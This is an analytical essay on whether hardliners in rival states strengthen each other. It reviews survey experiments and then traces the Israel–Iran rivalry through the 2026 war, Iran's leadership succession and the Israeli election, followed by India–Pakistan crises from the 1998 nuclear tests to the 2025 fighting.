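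Survey experiments can separate causes better because researchers randomly assign which event each person reads about. Allan Dafoe, Jessica Chen Weiss and colleagues found evidence in Chinese surveys that foreign provocations can increase public support for a tough response. Their study comes closer than the Israeli data to a rivalry between major powers, but it measures what people say in surveys rather than what the Chinese government does.

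In two earlier experiments, from 2019, Weiss and Dafoe tested how Chinese citizens judge their government's language in territorial disputes. People disapproved more of inaction if the government had first made an explicit threat to use force. But they approved of vague threats, even if the government then took no action. They also accepted restraint more readily if the government justified it by promising future success.

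A government under pressure can therefore use tough language instead of tough action. This may calm people at home who want a response, but foreign hardliners can quote the same words to an audience that may not know the threat was empty. The third link might then hold only for a government's language, not its conduct, which could still be enough to help hardliners in the other country.

Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran parallel experiments in two rival countries, China and the United States, which few researchers have done. In *Perspective-Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking*, published in 2024, they found that both publics think in ways that can sustain a security dilemma. Scholars have often proposed that people try to see the situation from the rival's point of view, but in these experiments doing so helped less than scholars had expected. It could even backfire if people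 thought the rival threatened their country's identity or goals. Someone who imagines the rival's point of view may conclude that the rival is hostile rather than afraid.

This weakens the case for Van Evera's remedy of teaching states to study their rivals' perceptions, at least for ordinary citizens. Officials with better information might react differently. The experiments also do not test whether people who see a larger threat then support hardliners more.

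Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks asked instead whether hawks can make peace more easily. In survey experiments published in 2019 as *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, they found that American voters reacted better to a peace overture from a hawk than to the same overture from a dove. Voters had more confidence in the policy and were more likely to see the hawk as a moderate. The hawk kept this advantage whether the overture succeeded or failed. These results support the domestic part of Schultz's argument about who can risk peace.

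The result also complicates the loop, because hostility from abroad may bring to power the leader who can make a peace offer at the least political risk. Together with Colaresi's finding, it suggests that moderates face more risk than hawks when a rival doesn't respond. But a hawk who owes his position to the rivalry may have little reason to make peace, even if he is better placed to do so.

None of these studies traces the full cycle of hardliners in two rival states strengthening one another. The Israeli election studies measure how attacks affect votes, and the death counts measure how violence affects later violence, but neither shows that the politicians who gained votes were responsible for the reprisals. The polls of Palestinians measure reactions to Israeli violence, regardless of which party ordered it. In the Chinese and American experiments, respondents read a scenario describing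 the rival's behaviour, so their answers cannot provoke the other country.

Joining the separate estimates would not solve this, because an attack that moves votes in one town may not change who governs, and a new government might have retaliated exactly as the old one would have. A convincing test would compare similar threats made shortly before and shortly after elections or leadership contests. If hardliners strengthen one another through domestic politics, threats made before these contests should lead to more changes of government and harder policy than threats made after them, and should later help hardliners in the country that made the threats.

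## Have Israeli and Iranian hardliners strengthened each other?

Iran and Israel both chose leaders in 2026, a year in which they were at war. In March, while Israeli and American aircraft were bombing Iran, its senior clerics gave the country's highest office to the candidate of the Revolutionary Guards, the military force that protects the Islamic regime. In October, Israeli voters denied Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's bloc a majority, although he had been warning them about Iran for more than thirty years. The rivalry seems to have helped Iran's hardliners, but it was not enough to give Netanyahu's bloc a majority in Israel.

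### Israel turns towards Iran, 1991–96

Israel and Iran did not always treat each other as the main enemy. Iran's revolutionaries broke off relations with Israel in 1979, but Israel still sold them weapons in the 1980s for their war against Iraq, which both countries feared. Trita Parsi argues in *Treacherous Alliance* (2007) that the end of the Cold War and Iraq's defeat in 1991 removed this common interest and left Israel and Iran competing for influence in the region. The United States did not invite Iran to the Madrid peace conference in October 1991, and Tehran hosted a gathering of groups that rejected the talks. From 1992, Israel's Labour government presented Iran as the greatest danger in the Middle East. Its foreign minister, Shimon Peres, predicted that Iran would have a nuclear weapon by 1999.

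In Parsi's account, Peres and the prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, used the Iranian threat to persuade Israelis and Americans that peace with the Palestinians was urgent, hoping to gain support for concessions. So the Israeli politicians who first made Iran the main enemy were moderates towards their Arab neighbours.

Parsi's critics think he gives too little weight to ideology and violence. Iran had helped to create Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement that was fighting Israeli troops, and it funded Palestinian groups that wanted to stop the peace process. Argentine prosecutors blamed Hezbollah and Iran for bombing the Israeli embassy in Buenos Aires in 1992 and a Jewish centre there in 1994, attacks that killed more than a hundred people. Iran denies involvement. On this view, Rabin and Peres were responding to a real danger.

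Violence helped an Israeli hardliner in 1996. That February and March, suicide bombers from Hamas and the Iranian-funded Palestinian Islamic Jihad killed dozens of people in Israel. Peres, by then prime minister, lost a comfortable lead in the polls, and Netanyahu beat him in May by less than one percentage point. But according to Parsi, Netanyahu's government at first toned down Israeli talk about Iran and explored whether tensions could ease.

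In Tehran, meanwhile, power was moving towards Ali Khamenei, supreme leader since 1989. A discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment (2022) describes his rivalry with Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, who had engineered his appointment and remained the stronger of the two until about 1993. Rafsanjani came to favour moderation at home and abroad, while Khamenei became the patron of the regime's most reactionary groups. The two men's quarrel over how to secure power is enough to explain this shift, although it came at about the same time as Israel's turn against Iran.

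### Ahmadinejad and Netanyahu

Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, a hardliner from the Guards, won Iran's presidency in June 2005. In October he quoted the founder of the Islamic Republic, Ruhollah Khomeini, as saying that the regime occupying Jerusalem must vanish from the page of time. Iran's own state broadcaster translated this into English as a call to wipe Israel off the map. In December Ahmadinejad called the Holocaust a myth.

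Netanyahu, then leader of the opposition, made these statements central to his case. "It's 1938 and Iran is Germany," he told a Jewish audience in Los Angeles in November 2006. His party, Likud, rose from 12 seats in 2006 to 27 in 2009, and he became prime minister again. But Likud had been unusually weak in 2006 because Ariel Sharon had split it, and Israel had fought a war in Gaza only weeks before the 2009 vote, so nobody can say how many of the 15 extra seats Likud owed to Ahmadinejad. Efraim Halevy, a former head of the Israeli intelligence service Mossad, saw a different benefit, calling Ahmadinejad Israel's "greatest gift" in 2008 because he had united the world against Iran.

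It is harder to find anything that Ahmadinejad gained from Netanyahu. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that experts believe Khamenei's son Mojtaba engineered Ahmadinejad's 2005 election victory. A defeated candidate, the moderate cleric Mehdi Karroubi, accused Mojtaba of interfering, which Khamenei denied. Security forces violently suppressed the protests over Ahmadinejad's disputed re-election in 2009 (Hafezi, 2026, *Who is Mojtaba Khamenei, Iran’s new supreme leader?*). His main opponent, Mir-Hossein Mousavi, had told him in a televised debate that his foreign policy had damaged Iran's dignity. Foreign hostility therefore gave Mousavi an argument against Ahmadinejad, who seems to have kept office because the security forces supported him.

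### Sabotage and the nuclear programme

Sabotage is a better test than speeches because each attack has a date and Iran's nuclear programme has measurable results. The record divides into two periods that support different conclusions.

Attacks on Iran's nuclear program do not seem to reliably strengthen Iranian hardliners. Between 2010 and 2012, assassins killed four Iranian nuclear scientists, and a computer worm called Stuxnet wrecked about a thousand centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Most investigators attribute the worm to the United States and Israel. Yet in June 2013 Iranians elected as president Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to settle the nuclear dispute. In 2015 his government accepted strict limits on enrichment in return for relief from sanctions.

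By the time of the next major attacks, Rouhani had little to show for his moderation. President Donald Trump had left the nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Hardliners had won control of Iran's parliament in February 2020, after the authorities disqualified many of their rivals. On 27 November 2020, assassins probably working for Israel killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist whom Netanyahu had named in 2018 as the head of Iran's weapons work. Four days later parliament passed a law, over the objections of Rouhani's government, that ordered the government to enrich uranium to 20 per cent and, unless sanctions ended, to restrict international inspections.

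Hardliners had been preparing this law before the killing, which gave them an argument for passing it at once and made it hard for Rouhani to ask for delay. Malenkov was in a similar position when the threats arrived, because his conciliatory policy had also produced little.

In April 2021 an explosion cut off power at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. Two days later Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent, close to the level that weapons require. Rouhani, a moderate who was still president, presented this as the answer to the attack. By May 2025 Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to that level, and when Israel attacked in June, Netanyahu said that Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs.

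Sabotage had led Iran to enrich uranium to 60 per cent, which the Israeli government later cited as a reason for war. But Iran might have done this anyway. Two months before the explosion, Khamenei had said that Iran could go to 60 per cent if it needed to. Supporters of sabotage could also argue that it delayed Iran by years, and that the stockpile would have appeared sooner without it.

### From proxies to direct attacks, 2024–25

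On 1 April 2024, Israel bombed an Iranian consular building in Damascus and killed a senior commander of the Guards. Iran responded with more than 300 drones and missiles, its first attack on Israel from Iranian territory. Before Israel retaliated, Ahmad Haghtalab, the Guards commander responsible for protecting nuclear sites, warned that Iran might revise its nuclear doctrine if Israel threatened those sites. In May, Kamal Kharrazi, an adviser to Khamenei, said that Iran had not decided to build a bomb but would have to change its doctrine if Israel threatened Iran's existence. After a second exchange began in October, 39 members of parliament asked the Supreme National Security Council to reconsider the ban on nuclear weapons.

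These officials cited Israeli attacks, but the doctrine did not officially change. They had more success on the military budget, which the Iranian government proposed to triple three days after Israel struck Iran on 26 October. Yet Iranians had earlier elected a moderate, Masoud Pezeshkian, as president over the hardliner Saeed Jalili, even though the campaign took place only weeks after the first direct attacks between the two countries.

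In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran for twelve days, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. Netanyahu justified the war by citing Iran's calls for Israel's destruction and its enriched uranium. Leading opposition politicians supported the attack, so hardliners did not have to win an argument over it, and Likud's gains in the polls were too small to give Netanyahu's bloc a majority. The army did benefit, as the finance and defence ministries agreed in July to add 42 billion shekels to defence spending over two years.

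Iran's parliament responded to the first war by voting to suspend cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors monitor the nuclear programme. But the important post of secretary of the Supreme National Security Council went that August to Ali Larijani, a pragmatic conservative who had helped to get the 2015 nuclear deal through parliament.

### A leader "hated by the enemy"

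The second war began on 28 February 2026, when an Israeli strike killed Ali Khamenei. The Assembly of Experts, a body of 88 clerics, had to choose his successor. *Intrigue, Power Plays and Rivalries* (Fassihi, 2026) describes a week-long fight in which the generals of the Revolutionary Guards defeated the moderates, who put up spirited resistance.

The Guards wanted Mojtaba Khamenei. He had never held a formal government post, but he was close to the security forces and had opposed reformers who wanted to engage with the West. The moderates wanted Rouhani or Hassan Khomeini, the founder's grandson. Larijani, who reportedly feared that Mojtaba would polarize the country, delayed the announcement after a disputed online vote on 3 March. When Pezeshkian apologized to neighbouring countries, the Guards' commanders reportedly pushed for a final meeting. It took place on 8 March, and by one account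 Mojtaba received 59 votes, exactly the two-thirds majority he needed.

Trump had already called him "unacceptable". Ayatollah Mohsen Heidari Alekasir, a member of the Assembly, cited this hostility as a qualification for office, which people rarely do so openly. According to Hafezi, he said that the Assembly had followed the elder Khamenei's advice that a leader should be "hated by the enemy", and that even the "Great Satan", meaning the United States, had mentioned the chosen man's name.

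The war as a whole seems to have helped Mojtaba. Accounts of the meetings describe a rage against Trump and Netanyahu that hurt the moderates, and the bombing allowed the Guards to insist on a quick decision. Trump's remark probably did not decide the outcome, because the Guards were pressing for Mojtaba from the start, and some Assembly members complained that the organizers had cut short the arguments against him.

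Israeli threats also gave the clerics no reason to choose a moderate. A threat can favour moderates only if choosing one makes people safer, but the defence minister, Israel Katz, said that Israel would treat any successor as a target. The Times of Israel's *Assembly member* also reports that the Israeli army confirmed bombing an Assembly building in the city of Qom.

The strikes directly changed the balance between Iran's factions. Ali Khamenei had reportedly asked in his will that nobody from his family succeed him, a wish he could have enforced more easily alive. On 17 March an Israeli strike killed Larijani, the most senior opponent of Mojtaba's rise. Glaser's account of how a foreign policy shifts power between factions assumes that they persuade or outvote each other, but in Iran in 2026 the foreign power also killed some of the people involved.

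### Who holds power in Tehran

Mojtaba Khamenei has not appeared in public since his election, which officials attribute to fear of assassination. Infobae's *Irán funciona sin un líder supremo* (2026) describes a committee of six men who make the main decisions together. Its members are Pezeshkian; Ahmad Vahidi, who commands the Guards; Mohsen Rezaei, a former Guards commander who is now secretary of the Supreme National Security Council; Mohammad Bagher Qalibaf, the speaker of parliament and a former Guards general; Ali Abdollahi, the armed forces chief of staff; and Abbas Araghchi, the foreign minister.

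Most observers think the Guards have gained power. *The Islamic Republic 3.0*, an analysis of the new leadership, calls them the decisive force in the country and says reformists and moderates are on the political fringes. ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?* (2026) mentions friction between the Guards and the government, and notes that even the president has spoken of difficulty communicating with the supreme leader. In a written message on 26 November, Mojtaba called on the Basij, a militia attached to the Guards, to extend its reach across Iranian society.

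Hossein Taeb, the head of the Basij, shows how a hardliner can gain from a war. He had lobbied the clerics for Mojtaba. In January the regime had killed thousands to put down nationwide demonstrations. The war strengthened patriotic feeling, and unrest stopped being an immediate danger to the regime. Since the war began, according to Infobae, Taeb's men have held nightly rallies in the squares that protesters might otherwise have filled, and have handed out rifles to loyalists. He has overseen almost 700 executions this year.

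Taeb's associates have also made money. ERR's Estonian summary of reporting in the London *Times* cites the journalist Yashar Soltani, who found that an ally of Taeb and four businessmen connected with him had received more than 80 million barrels of oil since June without a public tender. This gain came from control of a trade under sanctions and blockade, and did not depend on invoking an Israeli threat.

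Babak Vahdad, an analyst quoted in NDTV's *Mojtaba Khamenei Takes Over*, similarly explains the Guards' overall rise by saying that a crisis favours the institutions that control force and information. If he is right, war would have strengthened the Guards even if they had made no speeches about Israel. Vahdad also thinks the war accelerated a change that was already under way, which makes it harder to say how much of their present power the Guards owe to their enemies.

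The Guards' gain in power has hardened some Iranian policies but not all. The elder Khamenei refrained from closing the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. The new leaders have kept it closed to most traffic for months, and have hinted they might revive the nuclear programme if the American blockade continues. But on 9 November they sent Washington an offer that Infobae calls more flexible than their June offer. It would let international inspectors return within two days of American acceptance, and an Iranian official said Iran would stay in the talks even if Israel kept bombing Lebanon. Two days later Rezaei declared that no enriched material would leave the country.

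Ynet, citing the New York Times, reports that the main struggle in Iran is now between rival conservative camps, one of them pragmatic, so the old division between hardliners and reformists may also no longer describe the argument. Any deal with the US would still have to get past its opponents, whom Stephen N R identifies in *Why Iran's hardliners keep blocking a US deal* as Guards officers, conservative members of parliament, clerics and state media.

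### Netanyahu loses his majority

By the election of 27 October 2026, Netanyahu had led Israel through two wars with Iran, and an Israeli strike had killed Iran's supreme leader. The Indian Express' *Israel election results 2026* (2026) gives his bloc 53 of the 120 seats, down from 64 in 2022. The opposition parties won 48, and two Arab-led parties won a record 19. Ten of the 11 seats his bloc lost came from Likud, which fell from 32 to 27, and the ultra-Orthodox party Shas, which fell from 11 to 6. The far-right parties of Itamar Ben-Gvir and Bezalel Smotrich won 13 between them, compared with 14 on their joint list in 2022.

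The result does not prove that the wars with Iran lost Netanyahu votes, or even that they failed to win him any. In the months after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, polls often gave his bloc about 45 seats, so 53 seats may be a partial recovery. Voters were also judging the failure to prevent that attack, his corruption trial and the exemption of ultra-Orthodox men from military service.

Netanyahu continued to cite Iran after the vote. *After meeting Netanyahu, Herzog to task Eisenkot with forming government* (Azulay, 2026) reports that 67 members of parliament recommended Gadi Eisenkot, a former military chief who leads the centrist Yashar party, and that he was then asked to form a government. On 28 November Netanyahu proposed a unity government because of what he called an existential danger, and said Eisenkot could serve first as prime minister. He warned that a government dependent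 on Arab parties could lead to an Iranian-backed Palestinian state on Israel's ruins, according to the statement translated in JNS's *Netanyahu offers Eisenkot first turn as prime minister in unity government* (2026).

According to The Times of Israel's *Eisenkot-Netanyahu unity talks said to collapse, no further meetings planned*, Netanyahu reportedly asked to stay in office for an unspecified period to oversee a possible operation against Iran, and he had repeatedly urged Trump to renew the strikes. Eisenkot, who knew the military situation well, reportedly rejected the condition outright. Here a hardliner used the rival state as a reason to keep his post.

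By 3 December Eisenkot still had no majority, and Netanyahu remained caretaker prime minister. The obstacles had little to do with Iran. *Israel's Eisenkot courts ultra-Orthodox parties, again rejects Netanyahu's hand* (AFP, 2026) describes long talks about military service for religious students. *Build your own coalition* (Rosenberg, 2026) adds that the former prime minister Naftali Bennett refused to support a government that relied on the larger Arab-led list. An Eisenkot government would not necessarily be softer on Iran, so Israelis who wanted to remove Netanyahu could do so without voting for a dove.

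### The case for a real threat

Many Israelis, and many Iranians opposed to the regime, would reject the idea that hardliners on both sides created this conflict. Iran's leaders adopted hostility to Israel as a principle in 1979, when Israel was not threatening them, and they held to it even while Israel was selling them arms. They needed no provocation from Israeli hardliners to build up Hezbollah and support Hamas, the Houthis in Yemen and militias in Iraq, because these allies gave them influence across the region.

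Israel also had more to fear from Iran than speeches. Hezbollah had tens of thousands of rockets and began firing them the day after the Hamas attack of October 2023. Iran launched roughly 180 ballistic missiles at Israel on a single night in October 2024. It also enriched uranium to 60 per cent, a level with no convincing civilian use in Iran. An Israeli government without hardliners would have faced the same facts, and Rabin's government raised the alarm when there was much less evidence of a threat.

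Another part of the argument is that force has weakened Iran's hardliners. Ali Khamenei and many of the Guards' commanders are dead. A Tehran analyst quoted by ERR says that the Guards and the intelligence ministry suffered heavy losses in both wars, and that Israel's ability to hit secret meetings and newly appointed commanders has raised doubts about whether the two bodies can protect their own leaders. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran’s New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) reports Trump's claim that the war removed two sets of leaders and left a third that is "very rational" and "not radicalized". Clerical control has also loosened. Infobae describes officials' daughters with uncovered hair and restaurants in Tehran that serve French wine.

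Trump has an obvious interest in describing his war this way, but the November offer gives his account some support. The offer fits the deterrence model, as does another report from the same month. According to Digi24's *Se simt mai puternici din punct de vedere strategic*, American, European and Iranian officials say that Tehran toughened its position after Trump's party lost the midterm elections, because Iran's leaders thought the defeat had weakened him. This sign of American war-weariness seems to have encouraged them to ask for more. The two reports are hard to reconcile, since one describes new concessions and the other describes fewer, but neither suggests that restraint alone would have softened Iran's position.

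The argument is weak because it treats the regime's losses as losses for hardliners in particular. The Guards replaced the commanders they lost with other Guards, while the moderates lost the succession and then Larijani. A war can weaken an organization against its foreign enemy while strengthening it against its domestic rivals, and the evidence from Tehran mostly fits that pattern. The loosening of dress codes was a loss for clerics rather than generals, and the executions have continued.

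### How far each link holds

Israel and Iran clearly threatened and attacked each other, but hardliners were not always responsible. Moderates in Israel's Labour Party made Iran their country's main enemy, and Rouhani's moderate government announced Iran's most provocative step in uranium enrichment.

The evidence that hardliners gained by citing these threats is uneven. In Iran, the evidence is good for the law of December 2020 and the succession of March 2026, though hardliners already held strong positions in both cases. It is poor in Ahmadinejad's case, and moderates won the elections of 2013 and 2024 after Israeli attacks, which counts against the claim. In Israel, the bombings of 1996 probably decided an election, but Palestinian groups carried them out. Netanyahu won an election after his best-known quotations from Ahmadinejad, but that victory had several other causes. His warnings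 in 2026 have so far gained him nothing.

Policy hardened in both countries. Iran enriched more uranium, admitted fewer inspectors and closed the Strait of Hormuz. Israel went from secret sabotage to open war. Fear may explain Israel's change, but so may opportunity, because by 2025 Israel had badly damaged Hezbollah and Iran's air defences, which made an attack much less dangerous.

The claim that Israeli hardliners gain from Iran's reaction has the least support. Netanyahu cited the enriched uranium that Iran began to produce after the sabotage of 2021, and Israel's armed forces got more money after the war that followed. But most of his opponents agreed with him about the uranium, so it gave him no advantage over them.

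The two sides also gain and lose in different ways. Israeli hardliners have to win elections, in which voters care about conscription and corruption as well as Iran, and they can lose within months what they gained from a war. Iranian hardliners needed the support of 59 clerics and the Guards. Israel has killed Iran's supreme leader and many of its commanders, while no Iranian attack has removed an Israeli leader. Much of what Iranian hardliners used in 2026 came from the United States: Trump's veto on a candidate, the blockade and the sanctions. They could still cite all of these if an Israeli government softened its rhetoric.

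## Have Indian and Pakistani hardliners strengthened each other?

In the spring of 1998, hardliners in India and Pakistan could each point to nuclear threats from the other side, and by the end of May both countries had tested nuclear weapons. The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party, had just come to power in India. According to ADST, an archive of American diplomats' recollections, it had promised to make India "openly nuclear" and to challenge Pakistan's control of parts of Kashmir, a mainly Muslim region that both countries claim. A chronology published by FAS records that on 2 April the Pakistani prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, wrote to President Bill Clinton and other leaders that India's statements would oblige Pakistan to protect itself. Four days later Pakistan tested the Ghauri missile, which could carry a nuclear warhead. EBSCO's account of the crisis says India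 saw the test as a threat to New Delhi.

India exploded five nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998. Pakistan's Ghauri missile was probably not the main reason. Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee had reportedly ordered nuclear tests during his first government in 1996, which lasted thirteen days, and called them off when he could not find a majority. After the 1998 tests, he named China as a threat in letters to foreign leaders.

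The pressure on Sharif grew when Indian ministers connected the tests with Kashmir. On 18 May the home minister, Lal Krishna Advani, said that India's nuclear capability showed its resolve to deal firmly with Pakistan's "hostile designs" there. The next day Pakistan called an Indian crackdown in Kashmir a "direct military threat", according to Minnesota Daily's *Pakistan says India threatening to attack Kashmir, blames West* (1998), an Associated Press report. Sharif was still defending his restraint, but Benazir Bhutto, a former prime minister, said that he had "no guts to detonate a nuclear bomb". Mirza Aslam Beg, a former army chief, said that the BJP had threatened during its election campaign to use India's nuclear option and to "liberate" Pakistani-held Kashmir. He said that it had carried out the first threat and that he feared it would soon attack, according to Global Village Space,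 a Pakistani magazine.

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons on 28 and 30 May. Beg, who had cited Indian threats, got the policy he wanted, but India's tests might have been enough to bring that about without Advani's statement. Even without it, a Pakistani leader who left India as the only declared nuclear power in South Asia would have faced much the same taunts. But the statement made waiting look dangerous as well as humiliating.

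Pakistanis also had trouble telling which Indian leader's policy they were hearing. Business Standard's *Advani A Key Player In N-Gamble* reported that some observers thought Advani and the defence minister, George Fernandes, were more belligerent than Vajpayee. The newspaper suspected that the government had coordinated their differing statements. If so, Advani was not pushing a reluctant Vajpayee towards a harder line.

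It is harder to show that Pakistan's tests then helped Indian hardliners. Organiser's *Nuclear Test* (2023), an article in a Hindu nationalist weekly, justifies India's decision by citing nuclear remarks that Bhutto and Sharif had made in 1992 and 1994. Those remarks came before the Indian tests, so they don't show that hardliners gained from Pakistan's reaction. Critics of the BJP used that reaction against the party. Kashmir Times' *Pokhran‑II at 25* argues that India had held an advantage while Pakistan could not test without worldwide condemnation, and that Vajpayee threw it away.

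### Lahore, Kargil and the attacks of 2001 and 2008

In February 1999 Vajpayee took a bus to Lahore, where he and Sharif promised to intensify their efforts to settle their disputes, including Kashmir. In May, Indian troops found Pakistani soldiers holding mountain positions around the town of Kargil, on the Indian side of the Line of Control, the de facto border in Kashmir. According to South Asian Voices' *U.S. response 1998 nuclear tests*, Pakistan's army under General Pervez Musharraf had sent units into the area within eight months of the nuclear tests, or by about January. The fighting there was therefore not a reaction to the Lahore meeting. People still dispute how much Sharif knew about the operation.

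Baliga and Sjöström's provocateur model predicts that extremists will use violence only when a leader needs pushing. According to Kellogg Insight's article on the model, no terrorist attack preceded Kargil because Pakistan's intelligence service, the ISI, knew the army would attack anyway. This explanation works if the army chose Pakistan's policy. But Prime Minister Sharif was also choosing policy, and he negotiated with India and signed a declaration while his army was occupying hills on the Indian side. The model has only one leader per country, so it can't represent this split.

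Sharif agreed in July to withdraw from Kargil. In October he tried to dismiss Musharraf, the general responsible for the operation, and the army overthrew Sharif. Failure in Korea seems to have weakened hardliners in Moscow, but Musharraf ended up ruling Pakistan despite the failure at Kargil, because he did not have to persuade anyone who could remove him.

An attack later interrupted Musharraf's own opening. After September 2001 he sent troops to the Afghan border and tried to suppress militant groups inside Pakistan. In December gunmen attacked the Indian Parliament, India mobilized its army, and Musharraf moved his troops to the Indian border. Baliga and Sjöström argue that conflict with India relieves the pressure on extremists whom the ISI supports. They treat ISI sponsorship of the attack as fact, but Pakistan denied any role. Whoever ordered the attack, the militants gained time without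 having to persuade the government in Islamabad. The two armies faced each other for most of 2002 but did not go to war.

In November 2008 ten gunmen from Lashkar-e-Taiba, another militant group based in Pakistan, killed 166 people in Mumbai. Pakistan's new civilian president, Asif Ali Zardari, had wanted better relations with India. India's Congress-led government suspended talks but did not strike Pakistan, and six months later it won re-election with a larger majority. Vajpayee, whose government had fought Pakistan at Kargil, won the same number of seats in 1999 as in 1998, according to The American Interest's *The Pakistan Bump for India’s Ruling Party* (2019), although his vote share rose in the seats his side contested.

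Congress's restraint did not hurt it politically, even though many of its voters favoured force. In a 2009 survey, 37 per cent of them wanted India to destroy all terrorist camps in Pakistan, while 31 per cent preferred regular dialogue.

### Pulwama, Balakot and the 2019 election

On 14 February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama in Kashmir. Jaish-e-Mohammad, a group based in Pakistan, claimed the attack. On 26 February India bombed what it called the group's training camp at Balakot, inside Pakistan, and Pakistani aircraft struck back the next day. Indians began voting in a general election on 11 April.

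An analyst told BenarNews that the BJP had been "somewhat on the back foot" before Pulwama. ISAS (2019), a brief from the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore, cites a survey in which Prime Minister Narendra Modi's approval rose from 32 per cent at the start of the year to 62 per cent just after the Balakot air strike. The Quint reported that two important allies that had threatened to leave the BJP sealed their alliances with it soon after Pulwama, and that two smaller ones partly backed down after the air strike. Open's *Nationalism is back as a persuasive theme in this General Election* said that opposing a firm response would have been "political suicide".

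The BJP increased its majority, but it is uncertain how much the crisis contributed. Modi was already far ahead of his rivals. The Carnegie Endowment puts his lasting popularity first among the reasons for the victory, noting that 43 per cent of Indians wanted him back as prime minister before the vote, up from 36 per cent in 2014. In late March, according to South Asian Voices, only 2 per cent of respondents named national security as the most important issue, compared with 21 per cent for unemployment. The strike could still have had an effect, because Modi's popularity rested partly on his image as a leader who would protect the country.

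Gupta and Shrimankar, in *How nationalism helped the BJP*, used surveys by the Centre for the Study of Developing Societies, a research institute in Delhi. About 76 per cent of respondents had heard of the air strike, and 45 per cent of those voted for the BJP, almost 13 points more than among people who had not heard of the strike. If the strike caused the whole gap, it added nearly 10 points to the BJP's national vote share. That share rose by only about 6 points between 2014 and 2019, so it would have fallen without the strike. More likely, people who had heard the news differed in other ways, such as their interest in politics. The gap was similar among people with little exposure to the media, which partly answers this objection, but Gupta and Shrimankar concede that their data can't give a robust estimate.

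Their surveys also show the parties' supporters moving apart. Between 2009 and 2019, the share of BJP voters who wanted to destroy the camps rose from 47 to 58 per cent, while the share of Congress voters who preferred dialogue rose from 31 to 42 per cent. Question wording may have contributed, because the 2019 version mentioned the risk of a full-scale war. *A Computational Analysis of Polarization on Indian and Pakistani Social Media* (2020) found that BJP politicians called for escalation on Twitter more than politicians from other Indian parties did.

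A more careful comparison points the other way. Hintson and Vaishnav (2021), in *Who Rallies Around the Flag?*, studied voting near the funeral processions of the men killed at Pulwama. According to the passage quoted in Madhyamam's *Support for BJP waned after Pulwama attacks*, being close to a procession substantially reduced support for the BJP where it was the incumbent. Hintson and Vaishnav think voters blamed the party for failing to prevent the attack. In Israel, by contrast, attacks in a locality helped the right there. But comparing places near and far from the funerals can't reveal a rise in support that was the same everywhere, so the BJP may have gained nationally and still lost votes near the processions.

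After the election, the Indian government hardened its policy. In August 2019 it revoked the autonomy of Indian-controlled Kashmir, as the BJP had promised for decades. Two weeks later Pakistan's prime minister, Imran Khan, extended the term of the army chief, Qamar Javed Bajwa, by three years, citing the "regional security environment". This is the clearest case before 2025 of an Indian policy helping a Pakistani general. Bajwa's extension did not make Pakistan's conduct much harsher, because he wanted calmer relations. In February 2021 the two armies renewed their ceasefire in Kashmir.

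### Munir's speech and the Pahalgam attack

On 16 April 2025, Bajwa's successor, General Asim Munir, told a convention of overseas Pakistanis in Islamabad that Kashmir was Pakistan's "jugular vein" and that "we will not forget it", according to ThePrint's *Pak’s top general describes Kashmir as ‘jugular vein’, invokes two-nation theory*. He also asked his audience to teach their children the two-nation theory, the idea behind Pakistan's creation that Hindus and Muslims are separate nations.

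Pakistani leaders had said such things for generations. Munir spent part of the speech on the country's progress, which he said was only a question of "how fast", as The Express Tribune reported. The Week's *The two-nation theory* (2025) connected his stress on religion with troubles at home, at a time when Pakistan was forcing many Pashtuns and Afghan refugees out of the country. India replied with a statement from its foreign ministry's spokesman, Randhir Jaiswal, who asked, "How can anything foreign be in a jugular vein?" (Kerala Kaumudi printed the exchange on 18 April.)

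Four days later, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near the Kashmiri town of Pahalgam. Modi said they first questioned their victims about their faith. Many Indians blamed Munir's speech, but there is no public evidence that it prompted the attack, and the six days between them is a short time to plan one. Pakistan denied any involvement. Within days, Munir repeated the two-nation theory to graduating cadets, as The Statesman reported in *Pakistan Army chief reiterates Hindus and Muslims are ‘separate nations’*.

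India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, which has divided the region's rivers between the two countries since 1960, and closed the main land crossing. On 7 May it launched Operation Sindoor, striking nine sites that it described as terrorist infrastructure. Pakistan retaliated, and India then hit Pakistani air bases. The fighting stopped on 10 May. Pakistan says India asked for a ceasefire through the United States, while India says the two militaries arranged it directly. Both claimed victory. Their figures for losses differed so much that outside observers could not name a winner, according to Infobae's *Pakistán advirtió a India que sufrirá consecuencias “extremadamente dolorosas”* (2026).

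Modi announced a new policy on 12 May. According to PMIndia's *PM addresses the nation*, the official summary of his speech, India will answer any terrorist attack on its own terms, will not let nuclear threats protect terrorists' havens, and will no longer distinguish between terrorists and the governments that shelter them. Modi also said that Operation Sindoor was only suspended and that talks with Pakistan would be limited to terrorism and Pakistani-held Kashmir.

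If the provocateur model is right, Modi's refusal to distinguish between militants and their hosts helps provocateurs, even when India can tell the two apart. A small group that wants a war would know that it could provoke one by attacking India. Modi would answer that there is no real difference, because Pakistani officers openly attended the funerals of militants whom India had killed. If the Pakistani army does control these groups, the way to stop them is to threaten the army.

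### What the Pakistani army gained

On 20 May 2025 Pakistan's cabinet promoted Munir to field marshal, citing his leadership in the fighting. The only Pakistani to hold the rank before him was the military ruler Ayub Khan. In November parliament amended the constitution so that the army chief would also serve as chief of defence forces, with authority over the navy and air force. The amendment also gave field marshals their rank and immunity from prosecution for life, and moved constitutional cases from the Supreme Court to a new court. Munir took the new post in December for a five-year term.

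The conflict made it easier to give Munir these powers, but the army had been gaining power before it. Parliament lengthened the service chiefs' terms from three years to five in November 2024, when there was no crisis with India. The army had also helped break the party of Imran Khan, who had been in prison since 2023. As with Iran's Revolutionary Guards, war seems to have sped up a change that was already under way.

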